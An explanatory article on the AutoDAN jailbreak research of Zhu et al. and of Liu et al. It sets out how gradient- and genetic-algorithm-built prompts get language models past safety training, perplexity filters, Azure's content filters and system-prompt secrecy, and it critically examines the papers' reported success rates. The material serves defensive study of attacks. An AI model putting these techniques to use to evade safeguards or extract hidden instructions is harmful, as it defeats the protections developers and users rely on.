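# AutoDAN (Zhu et al.): readable adversarial suffixes and what they mean for jailbreak defense

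## The problem AutoDAN addressed, and the other method with the same name

AutoDAN is a method for getting a language model to answer requests that its safety training should make it refuse. It generates readable text that an attacker adds to the end of the request. Sicheng Zhu, Furong Huang and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research released it in October 2023. At the time, it looked adequate to filter out the gibberish that automatic attacks produced and blocklist the prompts that people wrote by hand. AutoDAN automatically generates readable text, which neither defense targets. Another group released a different method under the same name that month, so "AutoDAN" in a later paper may refer to either one.

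### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability near 1 and "purple" a probability near 0. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it.

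Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. This training makes "I'm sorry" a likely opening after a forbidden request and "Sure, here is" an unlikely one. The model can usually still write the forbidden answer, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes it do so. For example, if a developer trains a model never to praise pineapple on pizza, any prompt that gets the model to praise it is a jailbreak.

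The best-known early jailbreaks came from ordinary users. In late 2022 a Reddit user posted a prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks the model to play a character free of all restrictions. Many variants followed. These prompts are in fluent English, so no filter for strange text will catch them. But each one takes ingenuity to write, and most end up on public websites, where developers can collect them, block them and train against them. Few researchers expected hand-written prompts to keep working for long against these defenses.

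### Unreadable suffixes and the case for filters

Automatic attacks are not limited by how many ideas a person has. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG produces an adversarial suffix, which is text added after a request to make the model comply with it. The attacker first chooses a target response, the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a poem in praise of pineapple pizza". Once the model has produced those words, the most likely continuation is the rest of the answer. GCG therefore searches for a suffix that makes the opening as probable as possible.

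GCG starts from a fixed-length suffix of filler tokens. It computes the gradient to estimate how replacing the token at each position would change the probability of the target response. It uses these estimates to shortlist promising replacements, runs the model on a random batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. An attacker can also optimize one suffix on several requests at once, hoping it will work on many others (a universal suffix), and then try it on a model whose weights are secret.

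Nothing in this procedure favors sensible text. A token stays if it raises the probability of the target response, whatever its neighbors are, and the result is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code symbols. A person would see at a glance that something is off, and software can measure it with perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

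perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) )

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −2.30, −1.61 and −3.00, which add up to −7.60. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.90, so the perplexity is exp(1.90), or about 6.7. The model's average uncertainty was about that of an even choice among six or seven tokens. If every token instead had a probability of 0.00001, as tokens in gibberish might, the perplexity would be 100,000, regardless of the text's length.

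A gap of that size suggests a simple filter that flags every prompt with a perplexity above some threshold. However, ordinary text can hide gibberish by lowering the prompt's overall perplexity. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 6.7 precede 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 100,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 46, because the formula averages the logarithms. A filter can get around this by scoring a prompt in short windows.

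Two groups proposed such filters within weeks of GCG's release. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), found that prompts with GCG suffixes had very high perplexity. A perplexity threshold alone flagged too many innocent prompts, so they added prompt length as a second signal. Neel Jain and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), tested filters on whole prompts and on windows of text within them. They also tried to evade the filters by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG, but found it hard to keep the text readable and the attack strong at once. (A version of GCG with such a penalty, GCG-reg, later served as a baseline for AutoDAN.) The result was attractive to defenders because a filter takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the model it protects.

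Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN*, called these hopes "too optimistic" and claimed that an automatic attack can also be readable. AutoDAN builds its suffix from left to right, one token at a time, and weighs at each step how much a token helps the jailbreak against how naturally it continues the text. If the claim holds, a threshold low enough to catch the suffix would also catch a great deal of ordinary prose, and a program could write new suffixes faster than anyone could add them to a blocklist.

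### One paper under two titles

The AutoDAN paper was first titled *AutoDAN: Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues presented it under that title as a poster at Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), a workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference. In December 2023 they revised the preprint and changed the subtitle to *Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) published the paper under the new title in 2024, with the same nine authors and the revised preprint's abstract.

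Citations of either title therefore refer to the same method, but the two abstracts frame it differently. In the workshop abstract, Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models have a "seemingly intrinsic vulnerability" to readable attacks. The COLM abstract omits this claim and presents AutoDAN as a tool for testing models and understanding how jailbreaks work. This framing is easier to defend with evidence from a handful of models.

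### Liu et al.'s AutoDAN

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced the other method in *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, which the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published in 2024. Both groups objected that GCG's output is too easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues kept GCG's gradients and added readability, while Liu and colleagues dropped the gradients and started from text that was already readable.

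Their starting point is a hand-written DAN prompt. A language model rewrites it many times over, which gives a population of variants, and a genetic algorithm then breeds from the population. The fitness of a variant is the log-probability of the target response when the variant accompanies the request. The search is "hierarchical" because it works on two levels in turn:

- Among words, each word receives the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with its score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.
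- Among sentences, the fittest prompts pass to the next round unchanged. The algorithm picks parents for the remaining places, with better odds for fitter prompts. Parents swap sentences with each other, and a language model rewrites some of the offspring.

The loop ends when the model's answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. It then restarts for the next request, so it normally produces one prompt per request.

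| | AutoDAN | Liu et al.'s AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Sicheng Zhu | Xiaogeng Liu |
| Institutions | University of Maryland, Adobe Research | University of Wisconsin–Madison, USC, UC Davis |
| First release | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Conference | COLM 2024 | ICLR 2024 |
| Starting text | None | A hand-written DAN prompt |
| Search | Gradients, one token at a time | Hierarchical genetic algorithm |
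| Needs from the model | Gradients and token probabilities | Probability of the target response |
| Product | A suffix, for one request or for many | A rewritten DAN prompt for each request |

The "needs" row often causes confusion. Liu et al.'s AutoDAN needs the probability of a chosen text to compute its fitness score, and a chat window does not show that probability. Liu et al. describe their setting as white-box. Because the method uses no gradients, some papers still classify it as a black-box attack, meaning one that needs access only to a model's answers.

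Liu et al. tested their method on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. The attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack is judged to have worked, was 97.7% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with light safety training, and 60.8% on Meta's more carefully trained Llama-2-7B-chat. GCG reached 97.1% and 45.4% on the same two models, and the original DAN prompt reached 34.2% and 2.3%. The genetic algorithm barely beats GCG on Vicuna when there is no perplexity filter. With a filter, GCG drops to 39.2% on Vicuna and to zero on Llama 2, while the rates of Liu et al.'s AutoDAN do not change.

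These rates come from string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no known refusal phrase. The search stops on the same condition, so the method in effect optimizes for the measure used to score it. Liu and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, which gave success rates of 91.7% on Vicuna and 65.6% on Llama 2. The Llama 2 rate is higher than under string matching, presumably because some answers apologize and then comply. They tested Llama 2 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). They report that their algorithm does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust one.

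Liu and colleagues tested how much of their method's success came from the hand-written DAN prompt. On Llama 2, a plain genetic algorithm that started from a generic instruction to answer every query had a success rate of 27.3%. Starting from the DAN prompt instead raised that to 41.5%, using a language model for the rewriting raised it to 56.2%, and the two-level search added the last few points. The DAN prompt therefore helped a lot, but so did the rewriting, and even the generic instruction was written by a person. AutoDAN doesn't start from a hand-written prompt, and as a result it has trouble being both readable and effective on Llama 2.

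The evolved prompts could also transfer, meaning that a prompt optimized on one model worked on another. Prompts that Liu and colleagues evolved on Llama 2 worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo for 65.8% of requests, compared with 16.5% for GCG's suffixes. Llama 2 was more resistant to transfer, and prompts evolved on Vicuna succeeded on it only about 6% of the time.

### Why the two sets of perplexities do not compare

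Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 46 for their prompts on Vicuna-7B and about 54 on Llama-2-7B-chat, measured with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna-7B have a reported perplexity of 12. This lower figure is not evidence that AutoDAN writes more natural text.

Both groups ran GCG on Vicuna-7B as a baseline, but its perplexity is 1,532 in Liu and colleagues' results and 287,884 in Zhu and colleagues' results, nearly 190 times as high. Part of the gap arises because Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, as a continuation of the request, while Liu and colleagues scored the jailbreak prompt. The two groups also ran GCG with different settings, so the suffixes were different.

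The scoring model matters just as much. A text with high perplexity under GPT-2 may have lower perplexity under a larger model trained on more text. Models also split text into tokens differently, which changes perplexity even when the total log-probability is the same. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total log-probability of −20. If one splits it into 5 tokens, the perplexity is exp(4), about 55, but if the other splits it into 10, the perplexity is exp(2), about 7. Perplexity scores and filter thresholds should therefore be compared only when they come from the same model and the same portion of the prompt.

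### Which AutoDAN a later paper means

Readers can usually tell which AutoDAN is meant from the citation, which is to Zhu et al. for the gradient method and Xiaogeng Liu et al. for the genetic one. Where the citation is missing or careless, the labels AutoDAN-GA ("genetic algorithm") and AutoDAN-HGA ("hierarchical genetic algorithm") refer to Liu et al.'s method, as does any mention of a seed prompt. The AutoDAN scores in HarmBench, a widely used 2024 benchmark of attacks and defenses, are also for Liu et al.'s method.

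Liu et al.'s line also continues in methods with longer names. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same first and last authors as the 2023 paper but introduces a new attack, a black-box system that discovers jailbreak strategies and reuses them. It reached a success rate of 88.5% on GPT-4-1106-turbo, and 93.4% with human-designed strategies added. The paper describes the system as finding strategies "from scratch", a phrase Zhu and colleagues also use of their suffixes, so the phrase doesn't show which line a method belongs to. AutoDAN-Reasoning, also from 2025, builds on AutoDAN-Turbo.

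Confusing the two methods can lead to a wrong judgment about a defense. A classifier that has learned to recognize DAN-style role-play might well stop the prompts that Liu et al.'s method evolves from a DAN prompt, but miss Zhu et al.'s suffixes, which are built using gradients and don't start from one. If its developers report that it "resists AutoDAN" and they tested only Liu et al.'s method, their result doesn't show whether it stops gradient-built suffixes.

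Because two methods share the name AutoDAN, readers may need a citation to tell which one a paper uses. For example, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, adapt "an adversarial attack known as AutoDAN" to mislead AI agents that analyze compiled programs. Their abstract names no author for the attack, although it mentions a genetic algorithm. The body of the paper cites "X. Liu et al, 2023". The initial matters because they also cite a Y. Liu from the same year, for separate work on prompt injection.

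## How AutoDAN chooses each token

AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right and picks each token based on both how naturally it continues the text and how much it helps the jailbreak.

### The two objectives

Suppose the request is for a poem in praise of pineapple pizza, and AutoDAN has already written part of a suffix. It now needs a next token, x. Zhu and colleagues define two quantities that x should make as large as possible:

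target objective = log p(target response | request + suffix so far + x)

readability objective = log p(x | request + suffix so far)

The vertical bar means "given". Both quantities also depend on the system prompt, and the target objective includes the marker that opens the model's answer. For a universal suffix, AutoDAN averages the values over several requests.

The target objective comes from GCG. Zou and colleagues made the target response repeat the request instead of stopping at "Sure". A suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely, but the model wouldn't answer the request.

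The readability objective is a token's log-probability, which perplexity averages over a text, so each token with a high value lowers the suffix's perplexity, at least when computed with the attacked model.

### Why swapping tokens rarely produces prose

A GCG-style search can also optimize for both objectives if the attacker adds a penalty for unlikely text. It seldom produces readable prose, because the tokens in a fixed-length string depend on one another. For example, a search that swaps one word at a time can only get from "She plays the violin" to "She drives the truck" through "She drives the violin" or "She plays the truck". If it keeps only the best single swap at each step, it will rarely choose either of these. Changing an early word also changes the probability of every word after it, so one swap can make the rest of a fluent sentence unlikely.

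*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) reports this problem on harmless tasks. In one, a story describes a politician's healthcare plan, and the search must edit a sentence so that the model calls the plan "rash" instead of "sound". A GCG-style search with a readability penalty produced jumbled words, including "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" likely, but in the medical sense. Graham and colleagues argue that making text both fluent and effective may require several coordinated changes, which no single-token edit can make. They got better results when a second model periodically rewrote several tokens at once.

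The penalty also weakens the attack. When Jain and colleagues added one to GCG, they gave low perplexity a weight between 0 and 1 and the target response the rest. At a weight of 0.1, almost all suffixes passed a filter on the whole prompt, but only 20% passed a filter on ten-token windows, and the attack worked about as well as no attack. The same trade-off appears outside jailbreaking. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), a readability penalty removed strange tokens from optimized prompts but made them less similar to the prompts they were meant to reproduce. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) explains the trade-off more generally by noting that fluent language fills only a small part of the space of possible prompts.

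Writing the suffix from left to right removes most of the difficulty of keeping it readable. A new token can't disrupt later text, because there isn't any yet, and it can't change the probabilities of earlier tokens, because each of those depends only on the tokens before it. AutoDAN can therefore choose one token at a time, and at each step the model's next-token probabilities already rank the options by how naturally they continue the text.

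The drawback is that AutoDAN can't revise earlier tokens. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe how this can go wrong when the goal is to activate a feature inside a model. If a feature responds only to the word "foo", a search that only appends may produce "foo foo foo", although better text before a single "foo" might activate the feature more strongly. Their method starts with left-to-right search and then edits the result with gradient-guided swaps. Being limited to appending is a bigger problem in their task than in jailbreaking, because they measure the feature at the last token, but AutoDAN also can't fix a poor opening in its suffix.

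### The inner loop: choosing one token

AutoDAN can measure the readability of every possible next token with one run of the model, which gives all their log-probabilities. Computing the target objective takes a separate run for each candidate, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. AutoDAN therefore estimates the target objective to make a shortlist and computes it exactly only for the tokens on that list.

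The first step is preliminary selection. AutoDAN puts a random token in the new position as a placeholder. Inside the model, that token amounts to a long list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for all others. The gradient shows how fast the log-probability of the target response would change if each of those numbers rose slightly. AutoDAN combines the gradient's value for each token v with the token's readability:

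preliminary score of v = w₁ × gradient for v + log p(v | request + suffix so far)

It keeps the 512 tokens with the highest scores and adds the placeholder if it isn't among them. Zhu and colleagues set the weight w₁ to 3. (Their pseudocode prints a minus sign before the gradient, but their equation has a plus, which fits the aim of raising the target's probability.)

The gradient only approximates the effect of swapping a token, because it describes a tiny change to the input and a swap replaces the whole token. Cardoso and colleagues point out that using the gradient in GCG means assuming that the effect of the tiny change predicts the effect of the swap. The same assumption applies to AutoDAN.

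Fine selection then runs the model on every token in the shortlist and computes an exact score:

fine score of v = w₂ × log p(target response | request + suffix so far + v) + log p(v | request + suffix so far)

The weight w₂ is 100. It is so much larger than w₁ because the gradient and the log-probability have different scales. AutoDAN doesn't simply take the token with the highest score. It draws one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores, so that separate runs give different suffixes. At the default settings, the chance of drawing v is proportional to

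p(v | request + suffix so far) × p(target response | request + suffix so far + v)¹⁰⁰

AutoDAN thus samples each token from the model's ordinary next-token predictions, restricted to the shortlist and weighted heavily toward tokens that make the target response more likely.

### Why the balance depends on the context

A made-up example shows what the tilt does. If the suffix so far is "in the form of a", many words could come next, including "letter" and "song". If it is "by mix", almost nothing fits except "ing". To keep the arithmetic short, the shortlist has only two tokens in each case.

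| Suffix so far | Candidate | Log-probability of token | Log-probability of target | Fine score | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the form of a | letter (A) | −2.0 | −0.90 | −92.0 | 15% |
| in the form of a | song (B) | −2.3 | −0.88 | −90.3 | 85% |
| by mix | ing | −0.05 | −0.90 | −90.05 | 99.9% |
| by mix | table | −9.0 | −0.88 | −97.0 | 0.1% |

In both cases, the less readable token raises the probability of the target response from about 40.7% to 41.5%. After multiplication by 100, that gain adds 2 points, which outweighs the 0.3-point readability gap between "song" and "letter" but not the 8.95-point gap between "table" and "ing".

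Zhu and colleagues call this balance "entropy-adaptive". Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when one token dominates. They compare the effect to a method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which marks machine-written text by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of a chosen set of tokens. The bonus can change which token is chosen when entropy is high, but has little effect when it is low. AutoDAN's bonus varies from token to token but works the same way.

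The balance keeps text readable only while the candidates differ little in their effect on the target. If "table" had raised the target's probability to 45%, it would have scored higher than "ing", and the suffix would have read "by mix table". The larger w₂ is, the smaller those differences must be. When Zhu and colleagues raised w₂ from 100 to 150 on Llama 2, the average perplexity of the suffixes rose from about 225 to 769.

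### The outer loop and the convergence claim

AutoDAN uses the token drawn in fine selection as the new placeholder and runs both steps again at the same position. A second pass can find something new only because the gradient depends on the placeholder, so changing the placeholder changes the estimates and therefore the shortlist. Each token's exact score stays the same between passes.

After each pass, AutoDAN records the highest-scoring token. If it has already recorded that token at this position, AutoDAN appends the most recently drawn token to the suffix and moves to the next position. It stores the suffix as text and splits it into tokens again after each addition, so that the optimization uses the same tokens the model will get when someone types the suffix.

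AutoDAN takes about four passes, or steps, to choose each token, regardless of the model, the weights or the length of the suffix. A run of 500 steps produces about 125 tokens, but on Vicuna-7B the attack success rate usually peaks within the first 50 tokens. Zhu and colleagues keep the intermediate suffix that succeeds most often on the training requests.

The loop at each position always ends, but the argument Zhu et al. give for this has a gap. They argue that the placeholder is always on the shortlist, so the best score can never fall from one pass to the next, and it cannot keep rising forever because the vocabulary is finite. But the placeholder is the token that AutoDAN drew, which may not be the one that scored highest.

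In the example above, "song" has the best score, −90.3, but AutoDAN draws "letter" 15% of the time. When it does, "letter" becomes the placeholder and is guaranteed a place on the next shortlist, while "song" is not. If "song" drops out, the best token on the new list might score −91, which is worse than before.

The loop must end because the vocabulary is finite and every pass either records a new token or repeats a recorded one, which stops the loop. Steady improvement isn't guaranteed, because AutoDAN doesn't always carry the highest-scoring token forward. This makes little practical difference with four steps per token, but "converged" here means only that a token came up twice, not that AutoDAN found the best one.

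### What the ablations show

Zhu and colleagues switched off parts of the method to test which ones matter. They used Vicuna-7B with ten training and twenty test requests, and used GPT-4 to judge success. In place of w₁ they set a value p₁, the share of the model's next-token probability that the shortlist should hold. The shortlist depends only on readability at p₁ = 1 and only on the gradient at p₁ = 0.

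| What they removed | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target objective in preliminary selection | p₁ = 1 | Success rate near zero |
| Target objective in fine selection | w₂ = 0 | Success rate near zero |
| Readability in preliminary selection | p₁ = 0 | Perplexity above 100 |

(The paper prints the first setting as "p₁ ≠ 1", which must be a typing error, since it describes the case with no target objective in preliminary selection.)

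The third result explains much of AutoDAN's advantage over GCG-reg. GCG-reg considers readability only in fine selection, which can't choose a readable token if the shortlist contains none. AutoDAN works with any p₁ from 0.1 to 0.9 given a suitable w₂, and values of w₂ from 50 to 100 generally give suffixes that are both readable and effective.

The first result, that a shortlist of the 512 likeliest tokens hardly ever led to a jailbreak, is harder to explain. AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna-7B have a perplexity of 12, so most of their tokens must have a high probability under the model, and the shortlist should include nearly all of those. Perhaps the attack's success depends mainly on a few unlikely tokens. Zhu and colleagues ran each setting only twice and didn't test a shortlist that mixed likely tokens with random ones, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the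 gradient and how much from a more varied list.

Two other findings give reason to doubt that the gradient is essential. Cardoso and colleagues describe BEAST, a 2024 attack that also builds its text from left to right but uses no gradients. It samples likely next tokens and keeps the sequences that best serve its goal. *P(Yes)* (2026) used harmless puzzles to compare gradient-chosen changes to an answer with random ones. Using the gradient helped on some combinations of model and puzzle set, hurt on others, and took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. Neither finding tests AutoDAN directly, but defenders shouldn't assume that hiding a model's gradients would prevent readable attacks.

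### The cost compared with GCG

Each AutoDAN step requires almost the same computation as a GCG step. Both run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient, then forward 512 times to check the candidates. On a single 80 GB A100 GPU, a GCG step with a 20-token suffix took about 4.4 seconds on Vicuna-7B and 7.5 seconds on Vicuna-13B. AutoDAN's steps are faster than GCG's while its suffix is shorter than 20 tokens and slower after that, taking about twice as long between 100 and 150 tokens.

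AutoDAN usually reaches its best results within about 200 steps, so generating a suffix for one request on Vicuna-7B takes roughly 15 minutes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that AutoDAN takes about as long as GCG for the same number of steps.

A universal suffix takes longer to generate because the time per step grows in proportion to the number of training requests. A run that takes 15 minutes with one request would take about six hours with 25. GCG can save time by starting with one request and adding others as the suffix begins to work. AutoDAN doesn't use this shortcut because it can't revise the tokens it wrote before a new request was added.

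Jain and colleagues suggest measuring an attacker's budget in model evaluations. They estimate that GCG uses 513,000 evaluations for 500 steps on two models, or 513 per step on each model. At the same rate, 200 steps of AutoDAN take about 103,000 evaluations for one request and 2.6 million for 25. That is a lot for a researcher who wants to test many defenses, but an attacker needs to generate a universal suffix only once.

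### An independent test on image prompts

Most tests of AutoDAN involve jailbreaks, where it is hard to tell whether success comes from a good optimizer or a weak model. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested its optimizer on a harmless task with a known answer in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They took 100 human-written prompts for an image generator, produced ten images from each, and used several methods to recover the prompt from each image. The optimizers searched for text that matched the image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture.

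Williams and colleagues then compared each recovered prompt with the original, using a similarity score where 1 indicates the same meaning. AutoDAN scored 0.355, and PEZ, an older gradient method that produces unreadable text, scored 0.346. Two methods that don't search token by token scored higher. An ordinary image captioner scored 0.397, and PRISM, in which a vision-language model proposes prompts and refines them, scored 0.440.

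When Williams and colleagues removed AutoDAN's readability objective, its similarity fell to about the level of GCG and of a search that swaps tokens at random. The objective therefore improved similarity here, presumably because the original prompts were themselves more or less readable. AutoDAN with the readability objective was also the only optimizer that produced readable prompts, though they were not quite prose. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in moss, its prompt began "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head with smile".

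GCG and AutoDAN with its readability objective got the best CLIP scores of all the optimizers, well above the captioner's, but the captioner's prompts were closer to the originals. The optimizers succeeded in raising the CLIP score, but a high score was a poor sign that a prompt was the right one.

Williams and colleagues tested a modified version of AutoDAN. CLIP can't predict the next word, so they computed the readability objective with a separate language model. They also took the best-scoring tokens instead of drawing at random, kept five candidate prompts at a time and stopped after 16 tokens. Their results therefore support building text from left to right with a readability objective, but aren't evidence for AutoDAN's random draws or its repeated passes at each position.

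## How to read the reported success rates

Zhu and colleagues optimized universal suffixes on the first 25 requests in AdvBench and tested them on the next 25. Without a perplexity filter, AutoDAN succeeded on 88.0% of the test requests against Vicuna-7B, 89.3% against Guanaco-7B and 95.5% against Pythia-12B (the last two are also open models from 2023). The three rates are similar, but the models differ greatly in how often they refuse a request without a suffix.

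### What the bare requests achieve

| Success rate on 25 new requests | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 4.0% | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| AutoDAN, 25 training requests | 88.0% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| GCG, 25 training requests | 96.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
| GCG-reg, 25 training requests | 86.9% | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| AutoDAN, 1 training request | 77.6% | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| GCG, 1 training request | 44.0% | 57.6% | 88.7% |
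| GCG-reg, 1 training request | 34.4% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

Only one of the 25 requests succeeded on Vicuna without a suffix, so nearly all of AutoDAN's 88.0% success rate there is due to the suffix. On Pythia, 21 succeeded without one, which leaves four requests where a suffix could help. The Pythia rate is therefore the weakest evidence that AutoDAN works, even though it is the highest of the three. When AutoDAN had only one training request, its suffixes did slightly worse on Pythia than no suffix.

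GCG beat AutoDAN on all three models when both had 25 training requests. The case for AutoDAN rests on its results against a filter and with less training data. With one training request, all three methods succeeded every time on that request, but on Vicuna AutoDAN's suffixes worked on new requests far more often than GCG's. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that readable attacks generalize better from limited data. The pattern didn't hold on the other two models, since GCG-reg did about as well as AutoDAN on Guanaco and GCG did better than AutoDAN on Pythia.

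Small gaps in the table mean little, since each run has only 25 requests and one request changes its rate by four percentage points. The number of runs is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues describe each rate as an average of five runs. With one answer per request, that makes 125 answers, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.8%, but 89.3% and 95.5% are not. The 89.3% rate would fit 67 successes in 75 answers, or three runs.

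### Llama 2

Llama-2-7B-chat is a harder target. For this model, each run used one of the first ten AdvBench requests for training and 25 others for testing, with an empty system prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers. The number after each ± appears to be the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Success on training request | Success on new requests | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33.3% ± 57.7 | 11.7% ± 10.4 | 338,283 |
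| GCG-reg | 0% | 0% | 16,693 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 70 | 8.3% ± 28.9 | 10.4% ± 6.2 | 197 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 100 | 9.1% ± 21.7 | 11.3% ± 6.2 | 225 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 150 | 30.8% ± 48.0 | 35.0% ± 15.8 | 769 |

At the default weight of 100, AutoDAN does no better than GCG on new requests. It reaches 35.0%, triple GCG's rate, only at the highest weight, where its suffixes are least readable (perplexity 769). The success rate is therefore best quoted together with the perplexity.

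The spread also suggests how many runs went into each average. Each run either succeeds or fails on its training request, so one success in three runs gives exactly 33.3 ± 57.7, and four in 13 give 30.8 ± 48.0. Zhu and colleagues describe the results as averages of ten runs, but GCG seems to have had three and AutoDAN's best setting 13. If so, the standard errors on new requests (the uncertainty in each average) are about 6 points for GCG and 4 for AutoDAN. AutoDAN's 23-point lead is probably real, but three runs are few for a baseline, and AutoDAN's best setting was picked from three, while GCG had only one.

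Universal suffixes for Llama 2 did worse than suffixes optimized on a single request. Zhu and colleagues suspected a problem in their code, since more training data had helped on the other models. They also acknowledge that genetic methods such as Liu et al.'s AutoDAN can break Llama 2 with readable text at high rates. The poor results are therefore partly due to Zhu et al.'s method and don't prove that Llama 2 resists readable attacks.

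### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To test whether their suffixes transfer to other models, Zhu and colleagues optimized them on Vicuna-7B and sent them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service. Azure checks the prompt with one filter and the answer with another, so an attack has to pass the first filter, get the model to comply, and pass the second filter. For each step, the table gives the share of attacks that passed it and all earlier steps.

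| Survived | GCG | GCG-reg | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and output filter | 12.8% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and output filter | 0% | 5.0% | 28.9% |

Azure's input filter, which looks for harmful content, stopped about twice as many of AutoDAN's prompts as GCG's. AutoDAN still came out ahead because 83% of its prompts that got through worked on GPT-3.5 and 37% worked on GPT-4, compared with 19% and 0% for GCG. The output filter caught very little, especially from GPT-4.

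These differences are large, but they come from models that Azure offered in 2023, and developers have since changed both their safety training and their filters. The comparison also puts GCG at a disadvantage, because each method had only one model to optimize on, while Zou and colleagues had optimized their transferable suffixes on four at once. This is a fair test of the abstract's claim that AutoDAN transfers better from a single model, but it doesn't show that AutoDAN would beat GCG when both use several models.

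### Leaking system prompts

Zhu and colleagues also used AutoDAN to make a model reveal its system prompt. They took user-written prompts from a public collection, added an instruction to each to keep it secret, and used 25 for training and 25 for testing. There was no request to attach a suffix to, so AutoDAN generated the whole user message. The target response was the first 16 tokens of the system prompt. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer's overlap with the real system prompt, measured by the standard ROUGE score, was above 0.7.

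AutoDAN succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B. The baseline succeeded 2% of the time on both, but it was a single sentence asking for the previous instructions. There was no GCG baseline. One of AutoDAN's own prompts was a short, plain request that a person might type, so someone who tried a few phrasings by hand might well have done much better than 2%.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Both system prompts that Zhu and colleagues print as examples open with the same secrecy instruction, which is longer than the 16-token target response. If all the system prompts open this way, the target was identical in training and testing. But a 64-token target, which would extend past the shared instruction, gave similar results, so the shared opening probably doesn't explain the success by itself.

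### How the judge changes the rate

A success rate also depends on who or what decides that an attack has worked. The AutoDAN results come from several kinds of judge:

| Result | Judge |
|---|---|
| Vicuna, Guanaco and Pythia | String matching |
| Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | String matching, the stated default |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
| Ablations and choice of weights | GPT-4 |
| Prompt leaking | Overlap with the real system prompt |

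The 88.0% on Vicuna and the 35.0% on Llama 2 therefore aren't on the same scale.

Zhu and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with human labels. They combined ten suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B with 20 new requests and collected 600 answers from three models. Two authors labeled each answer, and counted it as a success only if the model engaged with the request, stayed on topic and produced something harmful. They found 48 answers too ambiguous to classify.

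| Model | String matching | GPT-4, simple question | GPT-4, detailed instructions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 80.5% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 1.0% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

Zhu et al. state that string matching overestimates success by 10, 15 and 9 points, which are the gaps between string matching and the better GPT-4 judge. The gaps to the human labels are larger, at about 11, 16 and 13 points, and on GPT-4 string matching more than doubled the success rate.

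If string matching overcounted by as much in the main results, the success rate on Vicuna would fall from 88.0% to about 77%, transfer to GPT-3.5 from 58.9% to about 45%, and transfer to GPT-4 from 28.9% to about 15%. These are rough estimates, because the study used different suffixes and requests. It also covered only answers to AutoDAN's prompts, so it can't be used to correct GCG's rates.

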